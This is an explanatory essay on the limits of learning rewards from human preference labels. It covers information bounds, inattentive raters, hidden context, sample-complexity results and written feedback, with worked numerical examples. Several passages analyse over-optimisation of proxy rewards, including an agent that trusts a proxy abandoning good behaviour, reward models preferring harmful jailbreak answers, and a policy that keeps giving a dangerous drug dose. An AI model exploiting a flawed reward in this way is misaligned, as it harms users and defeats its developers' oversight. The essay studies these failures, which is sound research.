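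Those estimates depend heavily on the theorem's assumptions that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. The researchers also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known classes with equal rewards, and *a* refers to a whole class. They argue that this would barely help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But if every outcome in which the power grid keeps running as it does now belongs to one class, and the agent can almost always attain that class, then *a* is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 2 bits. A bound that low would remove this argument that a safe objective is prohibitively hard to write, though it would not prove that writing one is easy.

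The definition of catastrophe has also changed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls the comparison with an unrelated goal problematic, because it depends on what an agent with that goal would actually do to its environment. The paper instead compares performance with the value if nobody deploys the agent, and with the value of a very simple random course of events that has no connection with human preferences.

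The information bound applies even to calibrated rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, replacing a proxy with the expected true reward given that proxy never lowers average performance, but the result can still be catastrophic. In the posterior-mean argument, optimisation never makes answers worse because the reference policy it starts from is no better than a random choice of relevant answers. In the catastrophe theorem, ordinary behaviour leads to much better results than a random attainable outcome, and the proxy does not reflect this. An agent that trusts the proxy completely may therefore abandon a good starting point for an outcome that only looks better.

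Keeping the agent close to its starting point avoids this. The same paper proves that some proxy improves on the best ignorant policies under a strong enough KL penalty, however few bits the designer can convey. The only condition is that those policies sometimes differ in true value. The proxy in the proof is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent normal noise. A small initial amount of optimisation against it raises average true reward in proportion to the variance of true value among the starting policies.

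## What preference labels cannot reveal about quality

The bound on total gain assumes that the policy has access to the exact quality of every answer annotators compared. A preference label provides far less information because it records only which of two answers the annotator chose. How much it reveals about quality depends on the pair's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the reward gap g divided by the noise scale τ.

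### The information in one label

Suppose we know that two answers differ by g, but either is equally likely to be the better one. Finding out which would give us one bit of information. A label that favours the better answer with probability p gives

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 for a label that is never wrong and 0 for a coin toss.

Several labels on the same pair can settle the question by majority. Out of n labels, the better answer wins np on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The majority is right about 95 per cent of the time when np exceeds n/2 by 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

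n ≈ 2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

For small gaps, p − ½ is about g/(4τ) and p(1 − p) is about ¼, so

n ≈ 10.8 · (τ/g)².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of labels needed.

| Gap ÷ noise scale | Better answer wins | Bits per label | Labels for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.044 | about 42 |
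| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0018 | about 1,080 |

(The earlier figure of 1,600 labels for a ratio of 0.1 came from a stricter test, a lead of two standard errors.)

### Equal answers and unnoticed differences

These figures assume that τ is the same for every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets it vary with how closely the rater looks. The probability that the rater prefers the first answer is

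σ(η + βg).

g is the reward gap the rater would find after weighing everything relevant. The attention multiplier β replaces 1/τ and can differ from pair to pair. The default η is a pull towards one answer because of, for example, its position, format or confident tone, and it does not grow with the gap.

The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which examining the options takes effort. If a rater maximises the expected payoff minus κ times the information gathered, the log-odds of the choice take this form with β = 1/κ. A difference that is hard to check therefore has less influence on the label. Xing treats the formula as a simplified model motivated by the theory and does not claim to derive it in full.

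A near-even split can then have quite different causes, as in these invented examples:

| Pair | True gap g | Attention β | Default η | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good recipes, the first slightly clearer | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52.5% |
| A correct drug dose, and a dangerous one deep in a long answer | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 52.5% |
| Two equally good answers, the first better formatted | 0 | any | 0.1 | 52.5% |

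Even with a million labels on each pair, the split would be the same, and a reward model would still learn a gap of 0.1. If the reference policy gives the correct and the dangerous dose equally often, the optimal policy at λ = 0.1 still gives the dangerous one 27 per cent of the time. With the true gap of 5, it would almost never do so. A correction for random flips would help only if the developer already knew how often raters had missed the error on this pair.

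More labels can even make the problem worse, as with the bonus for agreement. If the dangerous answer also sounds more confident, which gives it a default of 0.2, it wins 52.5 per cent of the labels.

Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. Any rewards and any levels of attention fit the labels perfectly if each pair's default is set to the observed log-odds minus βg. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that rank every compared pair in the same order as the majority still fit with a suitable β. A larger network or dataset doesn't remove the ambiguity, so the developer needs outside information about attention and defaults.

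Low attention is costly even when the developer knows β and there are no defaults. The statistical information that one label carries about the gap is β²p(1 − p), so near an even split, halving attention cuts it to a quarter. Xing also derives a minimum number of labels that applies to every estimator. To pick the better of two answers with an error rate of at most α, whichever answer is better, any method needs

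n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (βg)².

At βg = 0.1 and α = 5 per cent, the bound is 324 labels. Majority voting needs about 1,080, and no rule can work with fewer in this symmetric test, so the bound is too low by a factor of about three.

A second bound covers the choice among M candidate reward functions, even if the developer picks each new pair after seeing the earlier labels. If one label separates any two candidates by at most d nats of KL divergence, the chance of choosing the wrong candidate is at least

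1 − (nd + log 2) / log M.

With 1,000 candidates and d = 0.005, a 90 per cent chance of success takes at least 1,100 labels. Halving the attention raises the minimum to about 4,400.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose B and C are alike except for an obvious mistake in C, while A is written so differently that raters struggle to compare it with either. Raters prefer A to each of the others in 60 per cent of labels, but prefer B to C in 88 per cent. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C much more often than A does.

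Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Here they are 0.4, 2 and −0.4, which add up to 2, a warning sign that the model does not fit such data. A developer can check this only if the annotators' comparisons form a loop like this one, but in many preference datasets most answers appear in only one comparison.

Votes from Chatbot Arena contain loops because the same language models are compared repeatedly. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found that even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2 per cent of the variation in log-odds unexplained. In votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, sampling error alone left 2.5 per cent unexplained on average, and more than 3.5 per cent in only one run in 20. The misfit is therefore probably real but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

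The votes came from many people with many prompts, so a cycle in the preferences need not come from inattention. If three equally large groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every vote is careful. The absence of cycles doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because a fixed bonus for one kind of answer, such as the bonus for agreeing with the user, cancels out when score differences are added around a loop.

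### Disagreement that is not noise

When groups of raters want different things, a single reward can misrepresent every group's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. It learns from customers' preferences, including whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families.

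Suppose information about the grant makes answers 1 point worse for the 80 per cent of students to whom it is irrelevant and 20 points better for the other 20 per cent. If everyone labels without error, answers with the information win 20 per cent of comparisons. As with the split over short and detailed answers, the reward model learns a compromise that fits neither group, scoring answers with the information about 1.4 lower than those without it. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policy mentions the grant about once in a million answers, although mentioning it would benefit students by 3.2 points on average.

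Now suppose the benefit to low-income students is 2 points instead of 20. The average effect becomes a loss of 0.4 points, but no label changes. The developer therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether mentioning the grant does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

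If raters compare all pairs equally often, standard training recovers the ranking by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. This ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit if people's individual deviations from the average are independent and similarly distributed for every answer. The Pell Grant violates that condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice. Borda count also gives raters a reason to label dishonestly, because they can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

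Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects labels but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". To detect it, they have the reward model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability that the first answer wins is then

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the network which labels recorded helpfulness and which harmlessness. The share of variation in reward that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the mixture.

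An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25 per cent of jailbreak prompts. A version that predicts a full distribution of scores for each answer did so on 32 per cent when the researchers ranked answers by the mean, but on only 13 per cent when they used the 1st percentile instead. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66 per cent with that change.

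A large standard deviation and low rater attention both push the predicted probability towards one half, so the method could misclassify a flaw that most raters overlooked as a difference in taste.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs of answers whether annotators were divided or agreed. Using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they tested whether the predicted gap could identify the more divided of two pairs, where guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority choice. A model that predicts a mean and a variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, better than guessing but still low enough to miss many divided pairs. It predicted which answer people preferred just as accurately as the ordinary models did. An AI judge also chose a winner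 about as often on divided pairs in MultiPref (74 per cent) as on agreed ones (73 per cent).

Work from 2026 suggests that disagreement has several sources and that majority voting hides them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) examines experts who assessed AI safety in mental health and traces their disagreement to the frameworks they applied, not to demographic differences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes, research on disagreement mostly challenges the assumption that pooling labels recovers the true signal, but standard training also assumes that each rater has a preference to record.

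### Repeating labels and choosing pairs

Asking more people about the same pair measures the split more precisely but does not explain why they disagree. This problem arises in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which uses a dataset of hateful and offensive language with three labels per post. A two-to-one split might reflect a real difference in what people consider hateful or offensive, or one annotator might have misread the post. If every annotator errs 20 per cent of the time, 48 per cent of posts get a split vote. The same percentage get a split vote if nobody errs but 20 per cent of annotators firmly hold the minority view.

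Asking the same person twice separates these cases. The two answers would differ 32 per cent of the time if errors were independent, and never if the person held a firm view. Asking again does not expose a hidden flaw, though, because someone who missed the dangerous dose once will probably miss it again.

Choosing pairs well avoids wasting labels on easy ones. Suppose nine pairs have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 0.1. Giving every pair enough labels to settle the hardest one takes about 10,800 labels. Stopping early on the easy pairs cuts the total to about 1,170, but nearly all of those still go to the hard pair. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) proved in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* that a method cannot avoid this if it doesn't know the better answer's lead over 50 per cent in advance. The number of comparisons it needs grows as the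 inverse square of that lead, even if it chooses each comparison using earlier results. Asking raters for the best of several answers does not lower the bound in the worst case.

Complete rankings contain more information than single choices. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, show that the number of rankings needed is roughly proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the smallest gap that matters. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of answers, since one ranking of ten answers contains 45 comparisons. If raters name only the winner, the number of responses needed is also inversely proportional to how often the least successful answer wins. An answer that wins 1 per cent of the time could therefore raise the number about a hundredfold. The researchers also prove that no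 method can do substantially better in the worst case with either type of feedback.

A common rule is to label the pairs on which the reward model is least certain. This rule can fail when labellers are inattentive. When β is zero and there is no default, labels are as unpredictable as possible but carry no information about quality, so the developer would keep paying for random labels.

### Graded and written feedback

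Ratings can record how strongly someone prefers an answer, which simple comparisons leave out. If students in the Pell Grant example each rated the information either −1 or +20, the average would be 3.2 and the developer would know to include it. This assumes that a point means the same to every student. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on whether each rater preferred an answer slightly or significantly. On MultiPref, it predicted preferences with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 per cent for an earlier method that used only the winner. The two methods also made different assumptions about how ratings of similar answers are related, so the extra detail in the labels may not explain the whole difference.

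Written feedback can also tell the reward model why an answer is good or bad. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much this helps, using a strong language model in place of the human expert. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research, with a copy of each policy as its reward model. They paused training at intervals to have the expert model critique new answers and to update the reward model.

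The table gives each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessed answers.

| Use of expert feedback | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only to decide when to stop training | 8% | 39% |
| Put into the reward model's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
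| Used to retrain the reward model | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For stories, the researchers also trained a reward model on the expert's numerical scores without the critiques. With as much data as the version that achieved the full improvement, this scores-only model was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. Critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them. Comparing the scores-only model with the one trained on critiques does not isolate the value of the text, because the critique-trained model reasoned before scoring, while the scores-only model predicted a number directly.

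Ye and Benton tried sending the expert the answers on which the reward model was least consistent, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither selection beat a random one when they put the feedback into the instructions, though they ran each method only once or twice. The reduction in the number of assessments may also overstate the reduction in human labour, since writing a critique takes much longer than clicking on the better answer.

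### Helping raters look more closely

An expert writing a critique cannot mention an error they missed. Xing argues that when flaws are hidden, oversight has to raise β on the pairs that matter, for instance by helping raters check facts. In the example of the dangerous dose, raising β from 0.02 to 1 would make a single label right 99.3 per cent of the time. Xing does not test this with real preference labels. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's data on summaries, where discussion seemed to settle many of the researchers' disagreements.

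Developers might be able to use response times to find where raters need help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Sensitivity to the true difference varied sixfold between people. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences.

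However, both bars were in plain view. Someone who never notices a wrong dose may take as long to choose as someone comparing two equally good answers, and response times would then not distinguish the two cases either.

Closer checking also takes time, and since the number of labels needed falls with the square of β, a check that takes nine times as long saves rater time only if it more than triples β. This trade-off applies only when hurried raters still choose the better answer slightly more often than the worse one. If the worse answer's confident tone influences them more than the little they notice about quality, no number of quick labels will identify the better answer.
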